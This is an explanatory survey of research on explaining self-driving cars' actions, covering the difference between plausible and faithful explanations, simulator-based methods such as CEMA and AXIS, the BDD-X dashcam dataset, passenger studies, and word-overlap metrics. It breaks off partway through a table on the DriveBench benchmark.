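# Explaining self-driving cars' actions on real-world driving data

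## What an explanation of a driving action is, and what counts as real-world evidence

A self-driving car converts camera images and other sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Neural networks now do much of that conversion, and nobody can find the reason for a particular manoeuvre by reading a network's millions of internal numbers. Researchers have built methods that supply a reason in a form such as a sentence on a screen, a highlighted part of the camera image, or a named concept. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as information that gives a reason, or part of one, for an outcome in a form people can understand. An *action explanation* gives such a reason for something a car does. Passengers may want one when the car stops for no visible cause. Engineers want one to find faults, and accident investigators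 want one to establish what the car had detected before it hit somebody. It matters whether the reason is true of the system or only sounds right, because an engineer who acts on a wrong reason repairs the wrong part.

Suppose a car slows from 40 to 15 km/h as it nears a crosswalk, where a woman is waiting at the kerb and a tree casts a long shadow across the lane. The car's screen shows "slowing for the pedestrian", and most passengers would accept that reason. But engineers who replay the scene without her might find that the car slows exactly as before, because its software reacts to the shadow. "Slowing for the shadow" would then be the true explanation, though few passengers would believe it. Or suppose the software mistook a signpost for a cyclist and braked. "Slowing for a cyclist" would correctly report what caused the braking, even though there was no cyclist on the street.

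An explanation is *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing, *grounded* if the facts it states are present in the scene, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the system's action. If the shadow caused the action, an explanation that cites the waiting woman is plausible and grounded but unfaithful, while one that cites the shadow is grounded and faithful but implausible. If the phantom cyclist caused the action, an explanation that cites the cyclist is faithful but not grounded.

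### Why a convincing reason proves little

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Comparing an explanation with a "correct" one written by a person also measures plausibility, because it rewards the model for giving the reason a person would have given.

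A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this display without learning anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and critics can always find an input on which it fails.

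A reason can justify an action without explaining what caused it. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) call a decision justifiable if someone can say why it was a good one, whether or not the system made it for that reason. For example, if a car slows near a woman at the kerb, her presence justifies slowing even if the car was responding to a shadow.

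A model can also give plausible reasons without using the scene. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open vision-language models (general models that answer questions about images) on 520 real road images, some with artificially altered weather. The 26,788 yes-or-no questions were written from the driver's point of view, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models still gave confident driving decisions when the photograph was replaced with a blank image. Even with the photograph, a reasonable overall score could hide a tendency to give the same answer. On the bad-weather questions, SmolVLM scored 66.7% overall, but it got 85.8% right when the correct answer was "no" and only 43.8% when it was "yes". These were small models without special training for driving, so the figures do not directly apply to the software in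 a car. They still make it hard to treat a sensible driving answer as evidence that the model used the image.

### The systems that need explaining

The *planner* is the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. It usually outputs a *trajectory*, a series of planned future positions at fixed time steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the older, modular design, in which separate modules detect objects, locate the car on a map, plan, and control the vehicle. An engineer can inspect what passes from one module to the next, for example to see whether the list of detected objects includes a pedestrian. However, errors in one module carry over to the next.

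An *end-to-end model* learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a driving action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many such models still contain recognisable intermediate structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the surroundings, but training adjusts all of it to improve the final driving behaviour. As a result, no internal signal is guaranteed to mean "pedestrian".

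A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and text and produces both text and a trajectory. Many VLAs, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo, write a *reasoning trace*, a text about the scene and the decision, before they output the trajectory. If a trace mentions a pedestrian and then a decision to slow, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it.

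### Forms of explanation, and when they arise

Most people picture an explanation as text. Omeiza and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer: why the car did X, why it did not do Y, or what it would do if Z. They found many methods for the first question and few for the other two.

A heatmap highlights the pixels that weighed most in a network's output. Software typically estimates these by working backwards from the output to the image. The reader still has to decide what a highlighted patch of kerb means. Kuznietsov and colleagues give the more serious warning that a pixel's importance does not show that it caused the output, because the highlighting can often change while the output stays the same.

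Designers train chosen units inside the network to represent named concepts, so that an engineer can see which ones were active. Kuznietsov and colleagues review examples of this, including networks for labelling road images in which every internal channel corresponds to a visual concept.

A *counterfactual* states what would have happened if one thing had been different, for example that without the parked van, the car would have kept its speed. For image-based models, software can generate an altered image that flips the model's decision. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, reports an experiment in which people tried to predict a classifier's decisions on new road images. Twenty people without explanations were right 52% of the time, and 20 who had seen counterfactual images were right 70% of the time. The classifier had a hidden flaw, which was that obstacles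 on both sides of the road influenced its decision about whether the car could turn right. Of the people who had seen counterfactuals, 65% discovered this, while nobody in the other group did. Zablocki rates counterfactual images as faithful, and rates both heatmaps and driving models that describe their own behaviour as not faithful. The rating makes sense, since the model really did change its output on the counterfactual image. But the groups were small, and a yes-or-no classifier is much simpler to explain than a planner that outputs a whole path.

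Explanations also differ in when they arise. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after the decision, and the method that produces it may have access only to the system's input and output. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the 2018 paper that introduced the dashcam dataset BDD-X, distinguishes rationalisations, which justify behaviour afterwards, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state.

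It is tempting to suppose that a reason written *before* the action must be of the better kind. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes architectures in which the text and the trajectory both come from the same visual features and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text at all. Even where the trajectory generator does receive the text, the dependence may be slight. Write x for the images and other inputs, c for the reasoning trace and a for the trajectory. The model then works in two steps:

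p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | c, x)

The last term contains x as well as c, so information about the crosswalk can reach the trajectory either through the text or directly from the images. The formula holds in both cases.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish whether reasoning improves driving from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model computed its action. In their example, a fallen tree is in the car's lane. The model outputs reasoning that the next lane is clear and the lane line is dashed, and it changes lane. If that reasoning is faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the model drive straight on. They also show that a reasoning trace can agree with the scene and the action at every step even when the model computed the action another way. A consistency check can therefore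 reveal that a trace is unfaithful, but it can't prove that a trace is faithful.

### Four testing grounds

Researchers run tests like removing the tree in four settings, and "real-world" can refer to three of them.

| Testing ground | Who drives | Is the true state of the scene known? | Can researchers run a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The system under test, or a scripted driver | Yes, exactly: the software created every object | Yes. They remove the pedestrian and run the scene again |
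| Recorded driving (stored sensor data from real roads) | Usually a human | Only as far as the labels go | In part. They can edit the images and obtain a new prediction, but nothing in the recording reacts to it |
| Reconstructed driving (a simulator rebuilt from real recordings) | The system under test | Approximately, from the recording and its labels | Yes, most reliably near the recorded path |
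| Live traffic (public roads) | The system under test | No, only through sensors and later review | No. The same moment never comes back |

Simulation gives the cleanest experiments, but, as Guan and colleagues note, success in simulation does not establish that behaviour carries over to real roads.

Recorded driving offers scale, but a large dataset can still have labelling errors and gaps in coverage. PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, an NVIDIA dataset, holds about 1,700 hours from 25 countries, according to *ReDrive* (2026). In nuPlan, another large dataset, software generated the 3D object annotations, so the "true" position of a pedestrian may itself be a model's output. nuPlan also leaves out night driving and heavy rain because they would have degraded this labelling, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

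Reconstructed driving tries to combine real scenes with free movement. Software rebuilds a recorded street in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the model steers. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses 501 such scenes, each for a 20-second run, and treats the reconstruction as a strong reference for real behaviour because the car stays close to the recorded path. Further from that path, the images become less certain. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses vehicles that leave their recorded paths and expose sides that no camera filmed. It generates a complete vehicle from a single view, so a model supplies the unseen parts. *Cam2Sim* (2026) directly compares a real-world drive with a plain simulation and a reconstruction of the same street, but only for one steering model on one short route with three bends and some parked cars.

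Live traffic is the only setting where both the driving system and its surroundings are real. However, researchers can't repeat the same scene with, for example, a pedestrian removed to see whether the car would act differently.

### Whose action the explanation explains

In recorded driving, a human usually chose the action, so explaining it does not explain the decision of any automated system. This is a more serious problem than missing labels.

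Three actions at the crosswalk are easy to confuse, and a correct reason for one can be false for the other two. The first is the *human's recorded action*. The driver who made the recording braked to 15 km/h, perhaps after making eye contact with the woman. The second is the *model's predicted action*. Months later, a model receives the same images and outputs a trajectory that slows to 20 km/h, but no car follows it. The third is the *vehicle's executed action*, which is what a car would do if the model controlled it. Further software would have to turn the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the car might follow it imperfectly.

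Datasets of written reasons are a further step removed from the driver's own reasons. For BDD-X, annotators watched dashcam videos and wrote down why the driver had acted. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* acknowledges that these explanations are often an observer's rationalisations. A model trained on them learns what an observer would say. In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues identified this as a major limitation of the field, and added that nearly all driving datasets lacked the intermediate data from the vehicle's software that could have been used to check the explanations.

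Humans usually did the driving in these datasets, but not always. The nuPlan team deliberately had its operators drive manually, and says that most other datasets mix manual and automated driving. The automated stretches record a machine's choices, but without the machine's internal data they are no easier to explain than the human ones.

### Measuring trajectories, and what the scores leave out

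Researchers compare trajectories by distance. The *average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between two trajectories over all time steps, and the *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance between their end points. For trajectories a and b with T steps:

ADE = (1/T) × (‖a₁ − b₁‖ + … + ‖a_T − b_T‖), and FDE = ‖a_T − b_T‖

If the gaps at four successive steps are 1, 1, 2 and 4 m, the ADE is 8/4 = 2 m and the FDE is 4 m. Neither measures the direction of the error, so a trajectory that ends 2 m short of where the human stopped has the same FDE as one that ends 2 m past that point, in the crosswalk.

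What the distance means depends on the second trajectory. This is usually the human's recorded path, so a small ADE means good imitation. Manalu and colleagues instead compare a model's trajectory with the same model's trajectory after a change to its text or images. A large distance then means that the change strongly affected the model's output, but it doesn't measure how well the model drives.

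Comparing a model's outputs with a recording is an *open-loop* test. In a *closed-loop* test the outputs move the vehicle, in a simulator or on a real road, and so determine what the model sees next. If the model drifts slightly towards the kerb in a closed-loop test, the next image comes from the drifted position, and small errors can build up until the car is somewhere its training data never covered. In an open-loop test the drift starts again from zero, because the next image comes from where the human was. Open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating error, recovery, or the reactions of other road users, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out. They can also penalise a safe path only because the human took a different one.

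Published results for seven planners, collected in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), show this gap. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.72. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 m, but the best score, 65.89. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36; it would be close to −1 if open-loop error reliably predicted the driving score. With only seven planners, the correlation is uncertain (p = 0.43), and the closed-loop driving took place in a simulator.

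Open-loop testing can be informative. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop driving and an open-loop score that counts collisions, departures from the road and progress instead of distance from the human's path. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models and had different winners in its open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst. A very bad open-loop result is therefore probably informative, but a very good one may not be. The most problematic case for explanations comes from earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results of its day on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives. If that network were paired with a text generator, the output could include an accurate trajectory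 and a convincing sentence about the woman at the kerb, even though the planner had received no image of her.

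## Explanations built and tested in simulators

In *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023), Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues built a system similar to that pairing of a planner without image input and a text generator with it. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with ready-made towns, and used *visual question answering*, in which a model answers a question about an image. They describe their work as the first empirical study to explain driving actions this way.

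### A question-answering model in CARLA

The simulated car learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A route-finding algorithm laid out 15 waypoints through the town, and the car had to follow them. As the paper describes its inputs, the driving software received the waypoints, the car's position and speed v, its sideways distance d from the ideal line, and the angle φ between the car and the lane. It earned 100 points for reaching the destination and lost 200 for a collision or for leaving the road. At every other moment, it earned

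|v cos φ| − |v sin φ| − |v| |d|

This formula rewards speed along the lane and takes points away for moving across the lane or driving off-centre.

The researchers recorded video of the trained car and picked 50 frames for each of five actions: driving straight, following a bend to the left or right, and turning left or right at a T-junction. They wrote one question and one answer for each action. For a left-hand bend, the question was "Why is the car turning to the left?" and the answer was "Because the road is bending to the left." For a left turn at a T-junction, the answer was that there was no obstacle on the right and the car could turn safely.

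They then took a question-answering model already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on these 250 frames. The model converts the image into 1,024 numbers and the question into another 1,024, multiplies the two lists number by number, and uses the result to give each of about 1,000 stock answers a probability. The most probable answer becomes the explanation. The model chose the right answer for 80 of 100 new frames from the same town and a similar one. It was right on all 20 frames for each of four actions, but wrong on all 20 left-hand bends, which it mostly mistook for right-hand bends.

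We can learn very little from the 80% score. Each question had only one correct answer, so a lookup table that didn't use the image would have scored 100%. The score also measures only plausibility, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. At the T-junctions, where the model got full marks, the reason it gave was probably not the car's actual reason. The car turned left because its route went left, and none of the inputs listed in the paper would have shown whether there was an obstacle on the right.

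Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and that the car drove only in a stationary environment, without the other vehicles, pedestrians and bad weather found on real roads. They also warn that explanations produced independently of the driving software may not reflect its decisions. In their example, someone asks during a left turn why the car is turning right, and the model answers that the road is bending to the right.

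Atakishiyev (2024), in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, later tested LLaVA, a larger and more general vision-language model, with adversarial questions about five traffic scenes from BDD-A, a collection of real driving footage. LLaVA gave apparently correct explanations to ordinary questions but failed on the adversarial ones. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a better model and real footage did not remove the problem.

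### Re-running a scene to find a cause

In a simulator, researchers can also rerun the same moment with something changed. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, an explanation method based on such reruns. In one test scene, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right at a junction. The self-driving car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why.

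CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 alternative futures. In each one, the other vehicles follow destinations and paths that CEMA samples from the planner's predictions, and the planner chooses the self-driving car's manoeuvres again. The car changes lanes in some futures and stays in its lane in others. CEMA compares the two groups on each quantity r that the planner tries to optimise, such as travel time, acceleration and the absence of collisions:

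effect on r = (average r with the lane change) − (average r without it)

Suppose the car changed lanes in 60 futures and took 20 seconds on average to reach its destination, but took 26 seconds on average in the 40 futures where it didn't change lanes. The effect of changing lanes on travel time is −6 seconds. If this is the largest effect, the explanation is that changing lanes gets the car to its destination sooner.

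That explains the car's purpose, but the passenger may also want to know how the other driver influenced the lane change. CEMA therefore rolls back further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the lane change can vary too. It reduces each simulated future to yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle slows down or is slower than the self-driving car. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as the causes, and a program with fixed grammar rules puts them into a sentence. In this scene, the resulting explanation is that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating.

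Since the system's own planner makes the choice in every simulated future, a different planner would lead to a different explanation. This dependence is much better evidence of faithfulness than a match with an answer written in advance. However, the researchers chose the features by hand and did not include shadows on the road, so CEMA could never name a shadow as the cause. A regression also has trouble separating features that nearly always occur together, such as slowing down and turning right.

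In four scenes, CEMA's top-ranked causes agreed with experts' explanations. CEMA still found the same main causes when the researchers put 20 vehicles into the lane-change scene, which produced 180 features. In a survey, 200 people rated its explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other participants. Trust in self-driving cars was slightly higher among people who had already seen explanations, though it remained low. Several participants said they would prefer a more cautious car.

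On a real road, several of CEMA's inputs would be estimates:

- **The state of every vehicle.** The simulator supplied exact positions, headings, speeds and accelerations, while a real car has to work these out from its sensors. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, the cyclist would be missing from all 100 futures. If it mistook a signpost for a cyclist, CEMA's explanation could be faithful but not grounded.
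- **Other drivers' intentions.** The planner already had to guess these in the simulator, and CEMA's rankings barely changed when the researchers made the guesses much less certain. But that test only spread the probability more evenly over manoeuvres that the planner already considered. A real driver might do something else entirely.
- **What the planner optimises.** The planner in these tests has an explicit list of quantities. A network that learned to drive by imitating people has no such list, so engineers would have to infer one or do without explanations of purpose.

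An end-to-end network would also need camera images for every moment of every simulated future, whereas the planner in these tests needed only the vehicles' states.

### A language model that runs the experiments

The same group later replaced CEMA's statistics with a language model. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents the new system, AXIS. The language model receives a text description of the scene and a few commands for a two-dimensional driving simulator. It can add or remove a vehicle, change a vehicle's behaviour, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. After each simulation it writes a new explanation, for up to 10 rounds. In one lane-change scene, the explanation from the model DeepSeek-R1 cited a simulation in which the other vehicle did not make its manoeuvre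 and the self-driving car stayed in its lane.

AXIS was tested with five language models on 10 scenes of up to five vehicles each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it agreed with an expert's. Access to the simulator raised the average score for all five models, for example from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini.

The judge also had to pick the car's goal and its next action from four options each. Without an explanation, it was right about the goal 56% of the time, and the best AXIS explanations raised this to 73%. The results for the next action were mixed. Access to the simulator made three of the five models' explanations less useful. With DeepSeek-V3's AXIS explanations, the judge was right 45% of the time, compared with 53% when it had no explanation. The standard errors for individual models were about 10 percentage points, so small differences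 mean little.

The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage, because the researchers counted its best-scoring explanation from all the rounds but allowed the plain language model only one attempt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from picking the best of several tries, which a system in a moving car could not do without an expert's answer to compare them with. The researchers left tests with human readers for future work. Much stronger language models have appeared since the study.

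AXIS can also fail in a way that CEMA can't, because a language model interprets the simulations and can misrepresent even an accurate one. For example, Llama 3.3 sometimes removed a vehicle that had nothing to do with its earlier tests, then based its whole explanation on that result.

### How passengers reacted to vague and wrong reasons

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied how such explanations affect the people who hear them. Each of the 39 participants wore a virtual-reality headset, sat in a seat with a steering wheel and pedals, and took three automated rides through a CARLA town, each lasting roughly four to five and a half minutes. Participants couldn't take control. They heard spoken explanations such as "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

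The explanations came from a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple tests. The tree was trained on annotated driving data that the team had collected earlier. It predicted the car's action from the objects around the car, and the explainer compared this prediction with what the car did in CARLA. If they matched, the explainer traced the tests behind the prediction and put the most important ones into a sentence template. If they didn't match, the explainer instead applied fixed rules to CARLA's true data about the scene.

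A real car could do only part of this. It records its own actions, so its software could detect when the tree had predicted the wrong one. But it has no error-free list of objects, so the replacement sentence would repeat any sensor mistakes. Even when the tree predicted the right action, its explanation might not be faithful, because the tree was not the software that drove the car.

The researchers then edited the explanations to create three different rides. On the vague ride, passengers heard "traffic sign" for every traffic light, "road user" for every pedestrian, and "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to vans. On the other two rides, they heard specific descriptions with deliberate errors. One ride had a single wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. A wrong explanation might call a pedestrian a cyclist or describe a green light as switched off. The errors did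 not affect how the car drove.

| Average rating (7-point scale) | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride where half of the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer by hiding errors, but passengers rated the vague ride and the ride with one error almost equally safe. Some passengers complained that the vague explanations were unintelligible or badly timed. Another said they were reassuring because it "feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". That reassurance is worrying because the same wording would have hidden a mistake.

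The evidence on whether explanations make passengers want to take over is less clear. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) compared only the vague ride and the ride with one error from the same experiment, and concluded that specific explanations made passengers want to take over more. In the 2024 analysis of all three rides, the significant difference was between the vague ride and the one with 50% errors.

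The experiment had no ride without explanations, so it can't show whether a vague explanation is better than none. The 2023 report justifies this omission by citing earlier findings that even explanations with no useful information have positive effects on people. Each type of explanation also had its own route, so differences between the roads may have influenced the ratings.

### Identical driving, different explanations

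Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, avoided the problem with the routes by showing people exactly the same driving with different explanations. They made CARLA videos of 10 to 30 seconds, in which the car had to deal with situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road, a driver running a red light, or a flat tyre. The explanations appeared on the dashboard and participants also heard them. The 232 participants, whose average age was 23.6, took part online. Each of them received nine scenes and watched every scene with three different explanations:

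- An accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- The right action with the wrong reason, such as "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- The wrong action and the wrong reason, such as "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers later dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car had not driven perfectly in them, for example by exceeding the speed limit. The remaining 24 gave these averages:

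| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the columns were highly significant. People thought the car drove worse when its explanations were wrong, although the driving was identical. Their confidence in its driving was another 0.45 points lower when doing what the explanation described would have caused a crash. The errors had little effect on participants' general trust in self-driving cars by the end of the study, but participants felt they understood the cars' decisions less well than before.

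In this study, an explanation was "accurate" if it matched the scene. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so they could not test whether an explanation was faithful to the driving software. The results therefore apply only to errors that people can see.

Kaufman and colleagues did not test wrong explanations on real roads because they were concerned for participants' safety. They acknowledge that people might respond differently in a moving car than in an online survey. They still recommend that manufacturers deploy explanations only when confident of their accuracy, and otherwise perhaps not at all.

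### What should carry over to real roads

Simulators supply true object states, exact repeats and counterfactuals. A result is more likely to carry over to real-world driving data if only the experiment depends on these, and the explanation method does not.

The findings of the passenger studies are the most likely to carry over to real cars. The researchers needed a simulator to control the errors and the driving, but the reactions came from people. Passengers in a real car would probably also lose confidence if they heard a pedestrian described as a cyclist. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because physical danger could make errors more alarming, but passengers looking at their phones may not notice them.

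Re-simulation should partly work on real driving data. Engineers could save the list of objects a real car detected, delete one and rerun the planner to test whether its immediate choice depended on that object. This would work even if the list contained mistakes, because the planner originally used the same list. The further ahead engineers simulated, the more the result would depend on guesses about how other drivers would have reacted.

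The 80% score from the question-answering study is unlikely to carry over to real-world driving, because it came from five fixed questions and answers in an environment without moving traffic. The fallback to true object data is also unlikely to carry over, because that data exists only in a simulator.

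## Explanations learned from dashcam video

Human observers can supply reasons for a driver's actions in dashcam footage, even though the footage doesn't record the true positions of objects. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues collected such reasons for the BDD-X dataset and used them to train a system that writes explanations. BDD-X has since become a benchmark for explainable driving, according to *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language in BDD-X's explanations.

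### How annotators supplied the reasons

BDD-X contains 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, or more than 77 hours of mostly urban driving by people. Kim and colleagues recruited annotators who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator played the part of a driving instructor, marked when each action began and ended, and described the action ("The car is moving into the left lane") and the reason for it ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). This produced 26,228 annotated actions, almost four per video.

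To measure agreement, two people annotated each of 998 videos. Their texts were compared using CIDEr, a score for shared wording that gives rare phrases more weight. In 165 clips, both annotators described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.7 when compared with each other. Reasons from different videos with the same action scored 136.7. The annotators were clearly responding to the particular scene, but reasons from other videos still scored about two-thirds as high.

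### Tying the text to the controller

The system consists of two neural networks, a controller and a text generator. The controller receives the latest four video frames and measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the driver's acceleration and change of course. The text generator then writes a description of the car's action and a reason for it.

The controller divides the image into 240 regions and represents each region i as a list of numbers, xᵢ. It also gives each region an *attention weight*, αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines the regions into a single list:

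y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to y, so a map of the weights shows which parts of the image could have influenced the prediction. Kim and colleagues wanted the text generator to use the same parts. They compared three versions, all of which also gave the generator the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course:

- With *strong alignment*, the generator receives the controller's own y, so both networks share one attention map.
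- With *weak alignment*, the generator computes its own weights, α′ᵢ, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
- With *no alignment*, the generator computes its own weights and there is no penalty. Kim and colleagues call the output of this version a rationalisation.

The penalty for weak alignment is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights departs from another:

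α₁ log(α₁/α′₁) + … + α₂₄₀ log(α₂₄₀/α′₂₄₀)

Suppose there were only two regions, and the controller put 0.8 of its attention on the crosswalk and 0.2 on the sky. If the generator did the same, the divergence would be 0. If the generator's weights were swapped, the divergence would be about 0.83.

| Version | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Reasons that human judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.5 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
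| Strong alignment | 7.1 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 7.3 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D (a variant of CIDEr) compare the generated reason with the annotator's. Both scores improved with alignment, but alignment explains only part of the improvement, because the two aligned versions in the table were also trained to concentrate the controller's attention on fewer regions. Without this, weak alignment scored 64.2 on CIDEr-D, barely above the 62.0 for no alignment. Concentrating the attention also made the controller slightly less accurate, raising its average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

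The three versions scored about the same in human ratings. Three judges rated each of 250 video segments, and a reason passed if at least two of them considered it correct. Reasons passed on 66% of segments with weak alignment, 64% with no alignment and 62% with strong alignment. All three versions were much better at describing the action, with pass rates of 91% to 94%. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have made the reasons less accurate because a controller also attends to places where a stop sign could be, which leaves the generator with no object to name.

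Alignment is meant to make the explanation faithful by giving the text some connection to the network that made the prediction. However, an attention map has the same weaknesses as other heatmaps. High attention around a crosswalk could mean that the network responded to a waiting woman or to a shadow, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some highly weighted regions may have no causal effect on the output. In earlier work, a filter that kept only the regions with a causal effect removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels, but Kim and colleagues left this step for future work.

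The explanations couldn't influence the driving, because the researchers trained and froze the controller before they trained the explanation generator. They tested the controller only open-loop, so it never drove a car.

### What an observer's reason can teach

The annotators' reasons are rationalisations by observers, but Kim and colleagues defend them as typical causes of human driving that a viewer can infer from the scene. For example, a right-turn sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking. The researchers also point out that no human could have supplied the controller's reasons, so there were no true explanations to compare the system's explanations with.

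The generator therefore learned from observers' accounts of human actions, but the researchers then used it to explain a network's predictions. They found that alignment made the generator's explanations more plausible to people, and called this "a good sign". That judgment is reasonable only if the network reacts to the same things as a human driver, and not, for example, to shadows.

### Why similar wording is a poor test

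BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L, another common score, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, as *Prune2Drive* (2025) explains. Suppose a car slows for a woman at a crosswalk, and the annotator writes:

*The car slows because a pedestrian is waiting at the crosswalk.*

Two systems produce these explanations:

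*The car slows because a cyclist is waiting at the crosswalk.*

*It brakes for the woman standing by the kerb.*

The explanation with the cyclist is wrong, but it shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, along with 8 of its 10 two-word phrases, 6 of its 9 three-word phrases and 4 of its 8 four-word phrases. BLEU-4 combines these shares:

(10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.70

The explanation that mentions the woman is right, but it shares only the word "the" with the reference explanation, so its BLEU-4 score is 0. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review of systems that explain people's mistakes in practical tasks, also warns that an explanation can score well on BLEU and still name the wrong object.

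In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. On questions about what other road users would do next, it had the best ROUGE-L score, about 0.55, while most other models scored around 0.2. But when a language model graded the same answers for correctness and reasoning, GPT-4o and several other general models scored higher than DriveLM-Agent. Xie and colleagues concluded that its training had mainly taught it the dataset's answer format.

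*WorldVLM* (2026) still uses BLEU and ROUGE to measure the quality of a driving model's reasons, alongside a score that compares meaning. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reference reasons from existing annotations, so they are even further from the driver's reasons than the ones in BDD-X are. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) instead uses benchmarks with multiple-choice questions or a judge model, such as LingoQA, on the grounds that problems with existing driving benchmarks obscured what models could do.

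A judge model can recognise that "woman" and "pedestrian" may refer to the same person, but its grades depend heavily on its instructions. Xie and colleagues found that a judge gave very similar grades to different answers when it was given only the answer and the reference. The grades varied more once it also received the question, detailed criteria and a description of the scene. Even a perfect judge would still compare the explanation with an observer's reason.

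### DriveBench: the same questions without the images

Xie and colleagues also tested whether models needed the images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 moments from DriveLM. The questions ask what another road user is doing, what it will do next, what the car should do, and what the car's steering and speed will be. Twelve vision-language models answered them using the original images, images with 15 kinds of artificial damage (such as fog, water on the lens or a failed camera), and completely black images.

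For one set of multiple-choice questions, the models had to say whether an object was going ahead, turning left or turning right:

| | Correct with original images | Correct with black images |
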